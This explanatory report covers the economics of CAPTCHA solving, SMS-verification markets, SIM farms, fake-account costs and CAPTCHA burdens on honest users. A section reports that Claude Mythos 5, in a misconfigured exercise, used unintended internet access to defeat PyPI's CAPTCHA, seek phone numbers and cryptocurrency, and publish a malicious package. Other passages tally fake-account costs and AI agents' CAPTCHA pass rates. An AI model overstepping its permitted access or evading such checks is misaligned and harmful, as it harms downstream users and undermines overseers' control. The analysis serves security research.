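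Buyers get more for their money than they did in 2010. All seven services passed every trial of reCAPTCHA v2, the version with a tick box or picture grid, and all six that offered Cloudflare's Turnstile passed every trial of it. A perfect score in 100 trials can't rule out a failure rate of two or three percent, but most farms in 2010 got more than 10% of puzzles wrong. Only two services offered to solve hCaptcha's picture puzzles. Both passed all the easy ones, and ImageTyperz also passed all the hard ones, but 2Captcha passed only 58% of those.

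Response times suggest that software does some of this work. CapMonster and Capsolver answered reCAPTCHA v2 and Turnstile in 4 to 11 seconds, which Ousat and colleagues take as a sign of automation. Speed alone is weak evidence, since the quickest farms in 2010 also answered distorted text in under ten seconds. But F5 estimated in 2021 that a worker needed about 20 seconds for a reCAPTCHA, so a service that answers one in under ten is probably not using a person. Anti-Captcha, ImageTyperz and BestCaptchaSolver took 40 to 90 seconds, so they may use people or software running a full browser.

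If some sellers have automated, we would expect their prices to have fallen further. The simplest explanation is that a service that can answer for almost nothing only has to charge slightly less than rivals who pay workers, and it keeps the difference. CapMonster's low prices fit this, but Capsolver seems just as automated and charges about as much as the slow services. AZCaptcha is also hard to explain this way because it was both the cheapest service and the slowest, taking 102 to 132 seconds for reCAPTCHA v2. It handled neither hCaptcha nor Turnstile.

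The low prices stop helping with reCAPTCHA v3, as the last column of the table shows. It scores the visit itself, so an answer produced elsewhere contains little of the information Google looks for. On average, the services got a passing score in 23% of trials. If customers also pay for answers that Google rejects, the list prices and pass rates imply $3 to $17 per thousand accepted answers from the four services that ever succeeded. Sites with v3 are the more common case, since Ousat and colleagues found it on 67% of the sites where they detected any of the four checks.

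An AI agent can visit the site itself instead of getting an answer from elsewhere. In the same study, two agent programs running four different models logged in to a page protected by reCAPTCHA v3, using a browser identity that Google's check already accepted. Between 55% and 99% of runs finished the login, depending on the combination of program and model. Every finished login passed the check, so the choice of model affected whether the agent could fill in the form but not whether it passed.

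The running cost of such a login depends on the price of tokens. The combination that used the fewest tokens took about 6,600 per completed login, and the one that used the most took about 78,000. For a login to cost 0.3 cents, roughly 2Captcha's top price for one answer, tokens would have to average no more than 46 cents per million in the first case and 4 cents in the second. The comparison is inexact because the agent does the whole login, while the solver service supplies only an answer. The agents also had no puzzle to solve, and reading one would have taken more tokens.

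### An agent stuck for 270 pages

Claude Mythos 5, one of the most capable AI models of 2026, got stuck on a CAPTCHA, which is surprising if such a test costs less than a cent to pass. Its maker, Anthropic, had given it a hacking exercise and told it that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. The model set out to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. It needed an account to do this, and PyPI's registration page had a CAPTCHA.

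The published transcript runs to 1,022 pages (Capelouto, 2026, *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too*). A TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Reveals Rogue AI Agents Hate CAPTCHAs* (2026) places the CAPTCHA work on pages 45 to 140, pages 480 to 505, and a later stretch of about 150 pages, which add up to some 270 pages, or about a quarter of the transcript. At one point the model spent so long trying to decide which shape differed from the others that the challenge expired. Wang and colleagues had classed this type of challenge as easy. The model finally worked out that it had to answer and move on before a security token expired, and it uploaded the package.

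Anthropic reports that during the rest of the registration, the model used roughly 200 of the run's 1,881 actions to try email providers and about 260 more to look for a phone number, including an attempt to find cryptocurrency to pay for one. It never got a number, and it used a free disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked.

This was one run of one model on one website, and the model had no money. An operator with a few dollars could have bought the answer from a solver service. The episode is therefore weak evidence of the market price of solving a CAPTCHA, but it shows how expensive a general agent can be when it has to improvise, since a customer would have paid for all 270 pages of output.

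Time limits also affected results in Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs*, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 60% of live reCAPTCHA v2 challenges and Gemini 2.5 Pro 56%. GPT-5 did much worse because it reasoned for so long that challenges timed out. The same model had come first in *COGNITION*, which used stored images and had no time limit, so being able to read a puzzle evidently isn't enough to pass a live challenge.

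Other evidence from 2026 suggests that AI models now pass the tests more easily. In *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, the security writer Schneier (2026) compared the Mythos 5 transcript with unofficial reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed all 48 levels of "I'm Not a Robot", a browser game made of increasingly absurd CAPTCHAs. He concluded, "It's hard to know what to believe right now." If the reports are right, Astra can solve many puzzles that defeated the models of 2025. However, the game doesn't check a visitor's browser or network address, so finishing it doesn't show that Astra could get into a protected site.

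In October the vendor Proof of Human published a test in which hCaptcha and Turnstile missed most AI agents, while reCAPTCHA v3 caught most of them. The samples were small, and the company sells a competing check, so it benefits if customers lose confidence in the others. The choice of agents alone can tilt a benchmark in its publisher's favour. The same concern applies to Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents*, which compares five systems, including Roundtable's own, also named Proof of Human. hCaptcha (2026) has the opposite interest and maintains that its puzzles remain highly effective, partly because they raise attackers' costs.

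A university study by Ousat and colleagues offers a partial check on the October result. They gave each ready-made agent 20 attempts at each kind of page. Only one agent consistently passed reCAPTCHA v3, and it ran inside an ordinary user's browser. Several passed Turnstile, which agrees with the vendor's ranking of the two. Two agents that came with their own CAPTCHA-solving software passed hCaptcha, while others recognized the puzzle but failed to solve it. Perplexity's Comet refused to fill in the login forms.

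The studies seem to conflict mostly because they measure different things. An agent may read a picture correctly but answer too late, or solve the puzzle in time but be rejected because of its browser. Mythos 5 had trouble both reading the pictures and answering in time. reCAPTCHA v3 stopped most agents without showing them a picture, so better image recognition would not have helped them.

### Prices from 2006 to 2026

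The table gives every price in dollars per thousand, not adjusted for inflation. The farm and service prices are per thousand answers bought, some of which are wrong, while the model costs are per thousand successes.

| Year | Method and test | Price per thousand | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | People, distorted text | about $10 | Symantec employee's estimate from job bids |
| 2008 | People, distorted text | $1–$2 | Reported offers |
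| 2010 | People, distorted text | $1–$2 | Farm prices, Motoyama and colleagues |
| 2010 | Custom software lasting a million successes | $10 | Calculation from a $10,000 solver |
| 2012 | People, distorted text | $0.70–$1.00 | Farm price, Krebs on Security |
| 2021 | People, distorted text | $0.75 | Farm price, F5 |
| 2021 | People, reCAPTCHA | $2.99 | Farm price, F5 |
| 2023 | Farms, behavioural CAPTCHAs | about $1–$4 | Farm prices, Nguyen and colleagues |
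| 2024 | Oedipus, reasoning puzzles | $30–$130 | Reported by Salman and Bicakci |
| By 2025 | Halligan, 26 puzzle families | $24 | Reported by Salman and Bicakci |
| 2025 | GPT-5, easy puzzle types | under $100 | Estimate, Wang and colleagues |
| 2025 | GPT-5, hard puzzle types | 10 to 100 times the easy types | Estimate, Wang and colleagues |
| 2026 | Solver services, all checks | $0.10–$5.00 | Vendors' list prices, Ousat and colleagues |
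| 2026 | Solver services, accepted by reCAPTCHA v3 | about $3–$17 | Calculation from list prices and pass rates |

AI models have not made passing the tests much cheaper for most buyers. The large fall in price came before 2010, and most services still charge between $1 and $5 per thousand puzzles. At the prices measured up to 2025, general models cost more per success than hired workers. Specialised software has probably lowered the sellers' costs and may explain why a few services now charge well under a dollar, but those services produced nothing that passed reCAPTCHA v3. Even if solving the puzzles became free, a buyer would save at most about half a cent per puzzle.

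## What does a working fake account cost?

The half cent paid to solve the puzzle is a small part of the price of an account, and the puzzle was already a small part ten years ago. *Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) uses 2013 and 2014 prices from an earlier study of phone-verified Google accounts. A hired worker solved the puzzle for 0.07 cents, an email address cost half a cent, and a code sent by text message cost 14 cents, 200 times as much as the puzzle.

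Yet sellers offered finished Google accounts, phone verification included, for as little as 8.5 cents, which is less than the price of one code. The likely reason is that several accounts shared a number. SIM cards, the chips that give a phone its number, cost 14 to 42 cents each in bulk, and numbers with at least five accounts attached accounted for 58% of the abusive accounts. If a SIM card costs K and verifies m accounts, and each account also needs c for its puzzle and email address, then

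cost per account = K / m + c.

With five accounts per card, this comes to between 3.4 and 9.0 cents, and the market price falls inside that range.

A site can remove this saving by limiting how many accounts one number may verify. At 42 cents per card, three accounts cost 14 cents each, the same as buying a code for each, so a limit of three is low enough. Google has such a limit but doesn't publish it. But a site can't stop the operator from using the same number at hundreds of other sites, because it doesn't see registrations there.

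### An index of text-message prices

The best current price data come from the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, a daily record of what sellers charge to receive an SMS verification code for a buyer's account. It covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. Anton Dek, Jon Roozenbeek and others at Cambridge built it and published an analysis of one year's prices in *Science* in December 2025.

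According to the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index's *Methodology*, the team identified 17 sellers, ranked them by web traffic, and focused on the top ten. They wanted sellers whose prices and stock a program could read freely, preferably without logging in. Their script collects the price and the number of codes available for each combination of country and platform. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports that the index uses four sellers at any one time, with others in reserve. The averages below cover July 2024 to July 2025. Those for Turkey, Malta and Germany come from The Star's *How much does an army of bots cost?* (2025).

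| Country, across platforms | Price per code | Platform, across countries | Price per code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| Turkey | $2.54 | Amazon | $0.12 |
| Malta | $2.18 | TikTok, LinkedIn | $0.11 |
| Germany | $0.63 | X, Instagram | $0.10 |
| United States | $0.26 | Facebook, Grindr, Shopify | $0.08 |
| Britain | $0.10 | | |
| Russia | $0.08 | | |

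"The costs are absolutely trivial," Roozenbeek said in Reuters' *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025). That is true of most rows in the table, though a thousand Japanese codes would cost almost $5,000.

These are asking prices, and the averages give more weight to plentiful codes, so a large stock of cheap codes that nobody wants would pull an average down. Codes can also fail. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large seller and over 90% of the time with another. If both sellers charged 8 cents and gave no refunds for failed codes, a verified account would cost about 38 cents from the first and 9 cents from the second.

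Dek attributes much of that difference to the kind of phone number used. Companies sell virtual numbers by the thousand for business use, and these often carry a label that platforms recognize. A number on a physical SIM card from an ordinary carrier looks like any other customer's, but the seller has to buy the card and the equipment to hold it.

Some phone numbers are free. Public websites let anyone read the texts sent to shared, disposable numbers. *Your Code is 0000*, a 2023 analysis of these sites, found that messages connected with creating fake accounts rose from thousands a year in 2018 to millions. Some of the sites' operators appeared to have strong ties to sellers of phone-verified accounts.

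### Why prices differ so much

The Cambridge team attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and to rules that require buyers to show photo identification. Because both factors are present in both countries, it's impossible to tell from their prices alone how much each one contributes.

The price differences between platforms need another explanation, since the same SIM card can receive a code from any of them. WhatsApp and Telegram show other users an account's phone number, which reveals its country. Someone posing as a Brazilian voter on WhatsApp therefore needs a Brazilian number, but most readers won't notice if a Facebook account posting about an American election was registered with a Russian one. Roozenbeek also told Reuters that accounts on messaging apps may cost more because the apps vet new accounts more strictly, and described X as "quite lax".

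Reuters found on the index's dashboard that an American number cost about $3 for WhatsApp, three times the worldwide average, and 8 cents for X, slightly below the average. Expensive American SIM cards would have raised both prices, so WhatsApp buyers are apparently paying extra for a number that other people will see is American. However, WhatsApp may instead be rejecting cheap virtual American numbers that X accepts, which could produce the same pattern.

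### Do influence operations raise prices before elections?

The researchers also examined prices for eight large platforms during the 30 days before 61 national elections. The price of Telegram codes rose by an average of 12% and that of WhatsApp codes by 15%, while The Star reports that prices for the other six platforms stayed stable. The team suspects that people running influence operations were buying local accounts.

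Prices rose only on the two messaging apps, as we would expect if operators need local numbers only where voters can see them. A general rise in demand for fake accounts at election time would probably have raised prices on Facebook and X too.

But a price can also rise because supply has fallen. WhatsApp and Telegram may screen registrations more carefully before a vote, or a government may pressure SIM card sellers. Either would make successful codes scarcer on the apps that are already hardest to register with. The number of codes sold would help separate the two explanations, since extra demand raises sales and a shortage lowers them. But the index records stock rather than sales, and stock shrinks in both cases.

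Even if demand did rise, influence operations may not have been the reason, since fraudsters, marketers and political parties might also want more local accounts during a campaign. Dek says that state-level actors are hard to see in this market because they often rely on their own infrastructure. Extra demand for local numbers seems the most likely cause of the price increases, and covert political campaigns plausibly account for some of that demand, but prices alone are not enough to identify the buyers.

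The increases are also too small to deter buyers. A 15 percent increase on a $1.02 WhatsApp account is about 15 cents, which adds about $150 to the price of a thousand accounts.

### What raids, bans and closures did to supply

SIM farms supply many of the codes. A SIM farm is a collection of SIM cards in devices that can send and receive texts on all of them. On October 10, 2025, police dismantled one in Latvia in Operation SIMcartel, which Europol supported. Eurojust's *Decisive action against various online scams in Austria and Latvia* (2025) lists 1,200 devices and 40,000 SIM cards among the seizures. The network had rented out numbers from more than 80 countries, and its customers used the accounts to imitate bank websites and to pose as buyers of second-hand goods or as sons and daughters in urgent need of money.

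The State Police of Latvia estimated in *Starptautiskā operācijā “SIMcartel” Valsts policija likvidē IT infrastruktūru, kas izmantota tiešsaistes krāpšanās* that the service had helped create about 50 million accounts on more than 160 online services. One account per card on each of 160 services would total only 6.4 million, so the operators must have replaced their cards repeatedly, verified several accounts on the same service with one card, or both. Investigators had traced losses of nearly €5 million to the network, or about 10 euro cents per account, which is close to the price of a code. The true losses are probably higher, because that figure covers only victims in Austria and Latvia.

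Two months later, at the end of 2025, SMS-Activate closed. It was one of the sellers whose prices went into the Cambridge study. Twoline's *What Happened to SMS-Activate?* (2026) says the farms supplying it had come under pressure and some had shut down. Twoline is a competitor, so its account deserves some suspicion. According to News Anarchist's *SMS Activate is gone anyone moved to HeroSMS* (2026), which is no stronger a source, a successor called HeroSMS claims to run on "the same infrastructure". If the claim is true, the closure mainly removed a brand, and much of the supply of phone numbers remained.

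Russia's ban on registering accounts for third parties led sellers to suspend verification with Russian numbers by September 2025, at least for a time. The 8-cent Russian price in the table is therefore for numbers that sellers had withdrawn before the study came out. Sellers based in Russia continued to offer numbers from other countries.

The UK has banned possessing or supplying SIM farms without a legitimate reason. An earlier government consultation, *Preventing the use of SIM farms for fraud*, defined a SIM farm as a device that holds more than four SIM cards and can make calls and send texts. The law received Royal Assent on April 29, 2026, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Bill 2025*, although the University of Cambridge dates the law to April 2025. The ban took effect six months after Royal Assent. The fine is unlimited in England and Wales and £5,000 in Scotland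 and Northern Ireland. Baldock (2026), in *VodafoneThree helps police crack down on SIM farms*, reported eight arrests as the ban began.

The ban may have little effect on the price of a British code, because a British SIM card can receive its texts in a device abroad, as the foreign cards in Latvia did. Pressure on the companies that issue numbers avoids this problem. In October the telecoms regulator Ofcom fined one of them, Tismi, £437,500 for failing to prevent scammers from misusing its numbers (Jackson, 2026, *Ofcom fines Tismi £437,500 for failure to prevent misuse of UK phone numbers*).

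The police announcements report the number of arrests and cards but give no prices, so they don't show whether fake accounts became more expensive as a result. The clearest evidence that cutting supply can raise prices comes from the older study behind the 2013–2014 prices. It found that phone-verified Google accounts became 30–40% cheaper while sellers relied heavily on free internet phone numbers. Prices recovered after Google penalized registrations from the most abused providers. Maleki and colleagues caution that the timing doesn't prove the cause.

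### Accounts with a history, and home network addresses

Buyers pay far more for an account with followers and a history than for a new one. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts*, a 2024 study of 38,000 accounts listed for sale, found a median asking price of $298 on Instagram and $755 on TikTok. The Instagram figure is almost 3,000 times the price of a verification code. The accounts were listed for more than $64 million in total, an average of nearly $1,700, so a minority must have been very expensive.

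The price of an account with a history includes more than the cost of looking human. If the account has a large following, the buyer pays for that audience as well as the account's credibility, because the following can be used to sell advertising or direct people to a shop. Asking prices may also be much higher than what buyers pay. Platforms had acted against only 19.7% of the accounts that researchers identified as fraudulent.

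*A black market for upvotes and likes*, a 2018 study of paid online tasks, describes a customer who bought 2,290 YouTube accounts for $251.90, or 11 cents each. Real people created the accounts one at a time, using their own internet connections. The customer refused to pay for any account that asked for phone verification, so the price covered the workers' labor and the use of their connections, but not a phone number.

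An operator without such workers can rent residential network addresses, which belong to household internet connections and so look like those of ordinary visitors. Some sellers get these addresses almost for free, whatever they charge customers, because they hijack the connections instead of paying the households. In March 2026, authorities from eight countries acted against a service offering addresses in 102 countries. Investigators had found numerous victims of the malware used to gain access to those addresses, according to Eurojust's *Servers used for cybercrime around the world taken down* (2026).

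### A bill for 1,000 accounts

The estimate below compares the cost of a fake account on Facebook, where a code is among the cheapest, with one on WhatsApp, where a code is the most expensive. The prices come from different years, and the costs of network addresses and AI text are assumptions. An address is assumed to cost 5 cents per account for the month, a little under half of what the YouTube customer paid for each finished account.

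The text for one fake account would cost about 16 cents a month if the account posts five short messages a day for 30 days and a model reads 1,000 tokens of conversation before writing each 50-token message. That is 157,500 tokens at an assumed average price of $1 per million.

| Item | 1,000 Facebook accounts | 1,000 WhatsApp accounts | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle answers | $3 | $3 | 2Captcha's highest list price, 2026 |
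| Email addresses | $5 | none | 2013–2014 price, Maleki and colleagues |
| SMS verification | $80 | $1,020 | Cambridge index, 2024–2025 |
| Network addresses | $50 | $50 | Assumption |
| Total before any activity | $138 | $1,073 | |
| AI text for a month | $158 | $158 | Assumption |
| Total after a month | $296 | $1,231 | |

The phone number makes up 83% of the WhatsApp bill. On Facebook, it is the largest cost of opening the accounts, but a month of text costs about twice as much. The puzzle makes up 1% of the Facebook bill and a quarter of 1% of the WhatsApp bill, though WhatsApp may not show one to everyone who registers.

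The assumptions matter more on Facebook, where an address would cost more than the phone number if its price was more than 8 cents, compared with $1.02 on WhatsApp. A model priced at $10 per million tokens would raise the cost of the text to $1,575, more than the phone numbers cost on either platform.

AI has reduced the cost of the text. If a person needs a minute for each message, writing 150 messages for one account takes two and a half hours. At 18 cents an hour, roughly what a person solving reCAPTCHAs earned in 2021, the text for a thousand accounts would cost $450. The model would produce it for $158, about two-thirds less. However, few people working at that rate could hold a convincing conversation in the language of any country a customer chose, and a fluent writer at $5 an hour would cost $12,500. The saving is therefore largest for accounts that have to talk to people, and it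 is worth little to someone who only needs accounts to press a "like" button. The University of Cambridge cites a network of close to a thousand conversational accounts, 1,140 on X, that used generative AI to run automated conversations.

A fake account has to log in and click as well as write, and using an AI agent for this could raise the cost considerably. The agents that researchers tested in 2026 used between 6,600 and 78,000 tokens per completed login. At the same token price, one login a day for a month would add $198 to $2,340 per thousand accounts. An ordinary program that repeats fixed steps costs much less to run, but a behavioural check may recognize it more easily.

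AI has no comparable effect on the price of a phone number, which depends on SIM cards, the rules for buying them, and how many accounts a platform lets each number verify. The Google verification code of 2013–2014 cost 14 cents, which is within the current price range for large platforms' codes.

The bill also assumes every account survives. If the operator pays for the full month but only half the accounts last long enough to earn anything, the break-even value is 59 cents for a Facebook account and $2.46 for a WhatsApp account.

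## If passing is so cheap, what do the tests still achieve?

Puzzle answers make up about 1% of the cost of running a fake Facebook account for a month, so they hardly matter to someone who is already paying for the rest. But some abuse needs no account. A spammer who fills in comment forms on blogs doesn't need a phone number or a posting history, so puzzle answers may be the largest expense.

Princeton CITP's *Cheap CAPTCHA Solving Changes the Security Game* argues that a CAPTCHA still makes spamming more expensive, even if anyone can pay to pass it. On this view, the test only has to stop attacks that earn less per attempt than an answer costs. Large buyers at the time paid about $2 per thousand answers. The post leaves open whether $0.002 per answer deters enough abuse, and says that probably no one yet had the data to tell.

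### What $2 per thousand stops

The figures below are invented, except for the price of answers. In the first case, a spammer earns a $20 commission on one sale for every 40,000 comments. In the second, a ticket reseller gets a ticket in one of every hundred attempts and makes $50 on each. In the last two, a thief tries stolen passwords on a login page and charges $10 for each account that opens.

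| Invented case | Earned per 1,000 attempts | Paid for answers | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment spam | $0.50 | $2 | −$1.50 |
| Ticket resale | $500 | $2 | $498 |
| Account theft, 1 password in 1,000 works | $10 | $2 | $8 |
| Account theft, 1 password in 10,000 works | $1 | $2 | −$1 |

The test makes comment spam unprofitable except on pages where a comment earns more than four times as much. A ticket reseller pays only 20 cents in answers for each $50 ticket, and even a tenfold price increase would matter little, because solver prices, as Rijo puts it, "round to nothing" against the resale value of a ticket. Account theft falls in between. If one password in 10,000 works, each stolen account costs $20 in answers, so a CAPTCHA protects accounts that sell for $10 but not those that sell for $200.

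hCaptcha gives a figure for the overall effect. In February 2026 it said that it regularly sees total attack volume fall by 70–90% after a site installs its paid product, even at sites that already had other defences. The company sells that product, and it doesn't say how many sites it counted or how it chose them. Volume is also a poor measure of harm, because a charge per attempt removes the least valuable attempts first. Suppose a site faces 900,000 spam comments worth 0.05 cents each and 100,000 attempts at fraud worth 5 cents each. Stopping all the spam cuts the volume of attacks by 90% but the attackers' income by only 8%.

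hCaptcha has a better argument for keeping puzzles, which concerns rented home internet connections. An attacker can spread requests over millions of household addresses, each making only one or a few requests a day, so a site that looks for suspicious addresses finds very little. A puzzle adds a cost to every request, whatever address it comes from.

A test can also delay an attack that it doesn't stop. InternetUA's *Небезпечна помилка Anthropic* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 finally got past PyPI's CAPTCHA and published three versions of its malicious package, and that 15 real systems downloaded the package.

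### What honest visitors pay

The ten seconds an honest visitor spends on a test are worth about 4 cents at $15 an hour. That is ten to forty times the 0.1 to 0.4 cents an attacker pays for the same answer.

Rick Wash, who co-wrote a 2007 paper on using CAPTCHAs to screen out spammers, commented under the Princeton CITP post that screening works if making the task harder adds more burden for spammers than for honest users. Once spammers outsource the work, he wrote, extra difficulty burdens both groups equally, so it doesn't help. In money terms, honest users bear the greater burden, since ten more seconds cost an honest visitor 4 cents and add only about a twentieth of a cent to a farm's wages.

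*An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2023) provides the most detailed measurements. Its 1,400 participants, recruited through Amazon's marketplace for online piecework, solved 14,000 CAPTCHAs. Some knew that the study was about CAPTCHAs, while others thought they were testing account-creation forms. The second group was usually slower. The time ranges below cover both groups and the different versions of each test. The accuracy figures for programs come from earlier studies of attacks.

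| Test | Average time | Cost at $15 an hour | People's accuracy | Programs' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA tick box | 3–5 seconds | 1–2 cents | 71–85% | 100% |
| Distorted text | 9–15 seconds | 4–6 cents | 50–84% | 99.8% |
| reCAPTCHA pictures | 15–26 seconds | 6–11 cents | 81% | 85% |
| hCaptcha pictures | 18–32 seconds | 8–13 cents | 71–81% | 98% |
| Arkose Labs games | 18–43 seconds | 8–18 cents | not measured | not measured |
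| Geetest slider | 28–30 seconds | 12–13 cents | not measured | 96% |

Programs were more accurate than people wherever the table has both figures. The comparison is a little unfair to people, because the programs may have faced older versions of the tests, and because the human figure for distorted text is the rate at which participants agreed with each other, which rises to 73–93% if capitalization is ignored. Still, where programs do better, requiring several passes in a row widens their lead.

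Some people give up instead. In a follow-up study by Searles and colleagues, 574 people started a paid task with ten CAPTCHAs, and 174 of them (30%) quit. Those who thought they were creating accounts were more than twice as likely to quit as those who knew they had come to solve CAPTCHAs. A shop would probably lose a smaller share of its customers to one puzzle, because the participants faced ten forms in a row. No group filled in the forms without CAPTCHAs, so some people may have quit out of boredom. Doubling the pay also had opposite effects in the two groups, which suggests that results from groups of this size are noisy. But even a small loss matters. If one customer in 200 leaves and each would have brought in $10 of profit, the test costs the shop 5 cents per customer, more than the ten seconds spent solving it are worth.

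Searles, Prapty and Tsudik (2023), in *Dazed & Confused*, avoided the problem of paid volunteers by testing people who hadn't been told they were part of a study. For 13 months, they put reCAPTCHA v2 on a page where students at the University of California, Irvine, create accounts and recover passwords. More than 3,600 people solved over 9,000 challenges. The tick box took 1.85 seconds on average and the pictures took 10.4, for an overall average of 3.53 seconds. These are probably close to the best times to expect, since most participants were young and many were studying computer science.

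Based on average solving times, people have spent an estimated 819 million hours on reCAPTCHA since 2009, worth $6.1 billion at roughly the American minimum wage. The estimate is very rough because it assumes 100 million challenges every day, a number from 2010, and values everyone's time at an American wage. Distorted text, which Google has since retired, accounts for about 60% of the hours.

A CAPTCHA is worth visitors' time only if a site gets enough abuse for each honest visitor. If a moderator needs two seconds to delete a spam comment, deleting a million takes 556 hours, which is as long as 200,000 honest visitors would spend on a ten-second puzzle. A blog with 5,000 honest comments for every million spam ones should clearly keep its CAPTCHA, unless a spam filter can do the job in less time, but a site with as many honest comments as spam ones would waste more time than it saved.

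### Older and disabled visitors

Individual solving times differ widely from these averages. Searles and colleagues found that solving time rose with age by about 0.09 seconds per year across all the tests, but by 0.28 seconds per year on hCaptcha's harder pictures. At that rate, a 60-year-old would take about 11 seconds longer than a 20-year-old on the harder pictures.

The tests are a much greater burden on blind people. In an earlier study that Searles and colleagues cite, blind participants took an average of 50.9 seconds per test. At $15 an hour, that time is worth 21 cents, about a hundred times the price of an answer at $2 per thousand. The usual alternative to pictures is a sound recording, but people in that study got only 39–43% of audio tests right. *Dazed & Confused* cites a 2017 program that solved 85% of reCAPTCHA's audio challenges in about five seconds each. The recordings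 differed, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the alternative meant for blind people may be easier for software than for them. *User Perception of CAPTCHAS* (2024) reports that a more accessible design tested by Sauer and colleagues still had a success rate below 90%.

*ThermoCAPTCHA* proposes replacing the puzzle with an image from a heat-sensing camera, and reports a test with 50 people, 20 of them visually impaired. However, its timing method favours the new design. It timed reCAPTCHA from the moment the challenge appeared, but timed ThermoCAPTCHA only from the moment the participant submitted the image, which leaves out the time needed to take it.

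### Puzzles that defeat current models

Defenders can also look for new puzzles that are easy for people but not for AI models. Wang and colleagues created one in 2025 by redesigning a single animal puzzle, and two larger attempts followed in 2026.

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) showed in *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* that leading models now pass some existing logic puzzles 80–100% of the time. They then designed 27 new kinds, involving things like reflections, folded boxes and jigsaws with moving pieces. People passed 98.8% of the new puzzles in an average of 31 seconds, while the best model, GPT-5.2, passed 5.9%. Part of this gap comes from how they chose them, because they kept a kind of puzzle only if another model failed it more than 70% of the time and people passed it more than 90% of the time.

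They also argue that attacks would be ruinously expensive, since testing GPT-5.2 cost $3,122. GPT-5.2's scores imply eight passes in 135 attempts, or about $390 per pass. But an attacker would pick a cheaper model. Gemini 3 Flash had a 3.2% pass rate and cost $6.50 for the whole test, or roughly 40 to 50 cents per pass.

Even that is about a hundred times what a person would charge. At 2Captcha's 2021 rate per second of work on reCAPTCHA, a thousand 31-second puzzles would cost about $4.60. So even a puzzle that no software could solve would cost an attacker less than half a cent. That would put comment spammers out of business and raise the reseller's cost per ticket from 20 cents to 46. An honest visitor would lose 13 cents' worth of time on each puzzle.

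The other attempt, *Invisible in Space, Visible in Time* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), hides a word, an object or a walking figure in a three-second video of drifting dots. No single frame shows the answer, but people see it once the dots move. People chose correctly among six options 99.6% of the time, while the best AI agent scored 16.8%, about the same as guessing. However, a guess costs almost nothing and succeeds one time in six. A site would need to show three videos in a row to cut lucky guesses to one in 216, and honest visitors would have to watch all three.

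It's hard to know how long such a redesign would last. Zhang and colleagues say they are measuring a gap in current agents and don't claim that machines will never close it. Newer models have already replaced the ones in both studies. Schneier (2026), in *Training AIs to Solve CAPTCHAs*, quotes a result from Salman and Bicakci, who simulated a year in which a CAPTCHA operator altered its pictures every month to defeat their solver. The solver recovered every time, and it typically learned unfamiliar kinds of picture after one or two encounters. But the general model teaching the solver could solve every altered picture, so the simulation doesn't show how quickly software would learn a puzzle that general models can't solve.

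hCaptcha treats its puzzles as disposable, and discards or changes one when programs start to pass it more often. That may work for a company with staff to invent replacements, but visitors then keep meeting puzzles they haven't seen before. Practice helps even with a tick box, where the Irvine students' first attempt took 35% longer than their tenth.

### Why sites score visitors instead

Behavioural checks let most visitors skip the puzzle. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, introduced a check of this kind, Turnstile, in 2022. Rijo reports that the company said at the time that the change had cut its use of challenges by 91% and the average time spent in a challenge from 32 seconds to about one second. If an honest visitor's time is worth $15 an hour, that lowers the cost of a challenge from 13 cents to 0.4 cents, about what an attacker pays for an answer.

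Programs also pass less often when a test checks how the visitor behaves as well as what they answer. In *HLL*, Song, Su and colleagues (2026) gave eight AI agents ten kinds of puzzle. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, passing 90% of the plain versions and 62% of the harder ones. When the test also required plausible clicks and drags, Claude's success rate on the eight kinds that allowed this check fell from 88% to 24%, and no agent passed more than 45%. The study tested only agents, so it doesn't show how many people the stricter rules would turn away.

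To score visitors, a company has to collect data about them. Besides movements, the browser and the network address, Rijo lists typing rhythm, device type and, for Google, any Google cookies, which are small files that let a site recognize a returning browser. Cloudflare stopped using Google's service in 2020, partly over what Google might do with the data. In their Irvine paper, Searles and colleagues call reCAPTCHA a "tracking cookie farm" that only poses as security, though their evidence that Google collects the data is much stronger than their evidence of its motive. They value its cookies at $888 billion, but this counts a new cookie, worth $2.70 over its lifetime, for each of 329 billion sessions. One browser can use the same cookie for many sessions, so the true value must be far lower.

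Google's trial of hand gestures requires even more of visitors. According to Kaspersky's *AI beat CAPTCHA. What's next?*, they must allow access to their camera and record a short video, in which software tracks 21 points on the hand. Anyone who has no camera or can't make the gesture will need another way in.

Scoring also flags some real people as possible bots. The Irvine students had to log in to the university's network to reach the page, so the researchers were confident they were human. Google still gave about 20% of them a picture puzzle. People who guard their privacy may fare worse. Anecdotally, users of Tor, a browser that hides its user's network address, get more puzzles and harder ones.

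A wrongly suspected student at Irvine lost about ten seconds, but a site that uses reCAPTCHA v3 may refuse visitors with low scores outright. If a site with a million human visitors refused 1% of them, it would turn away 10,000 people. They would have trouble finding out why, because Google's reply to the website, as Rijo describes it, contains a score but no reasons.

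## What happens to a platform when users cannot tell who is human?

Forum readers usually can't check who wrote a comment, just as used-car buyers can't see how the last owner treated the engine. Akerlof (1970) showed in *The Market for "Lemons"* that this kind of ignorance can destroy a market even when every car in it has a willing buyer.

Used-car buyers can't tell good cars from lemons, so both sell for the same price. That price reflects the quality of the average car and is too low for owners of good cars, so they don't sell. The average then falls, buyers offer less, and owners of fairly good cars drop out too. In Akerlof's numerical example, cars range evenly in quality from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality, so every sale could leave both sides better off. But at a price of p, only owners of cars with a quality of p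 or less will sell. Those cars have an average quality of p/2, so they are worth only ¾p to buyers, who therefore won't buy at any price.

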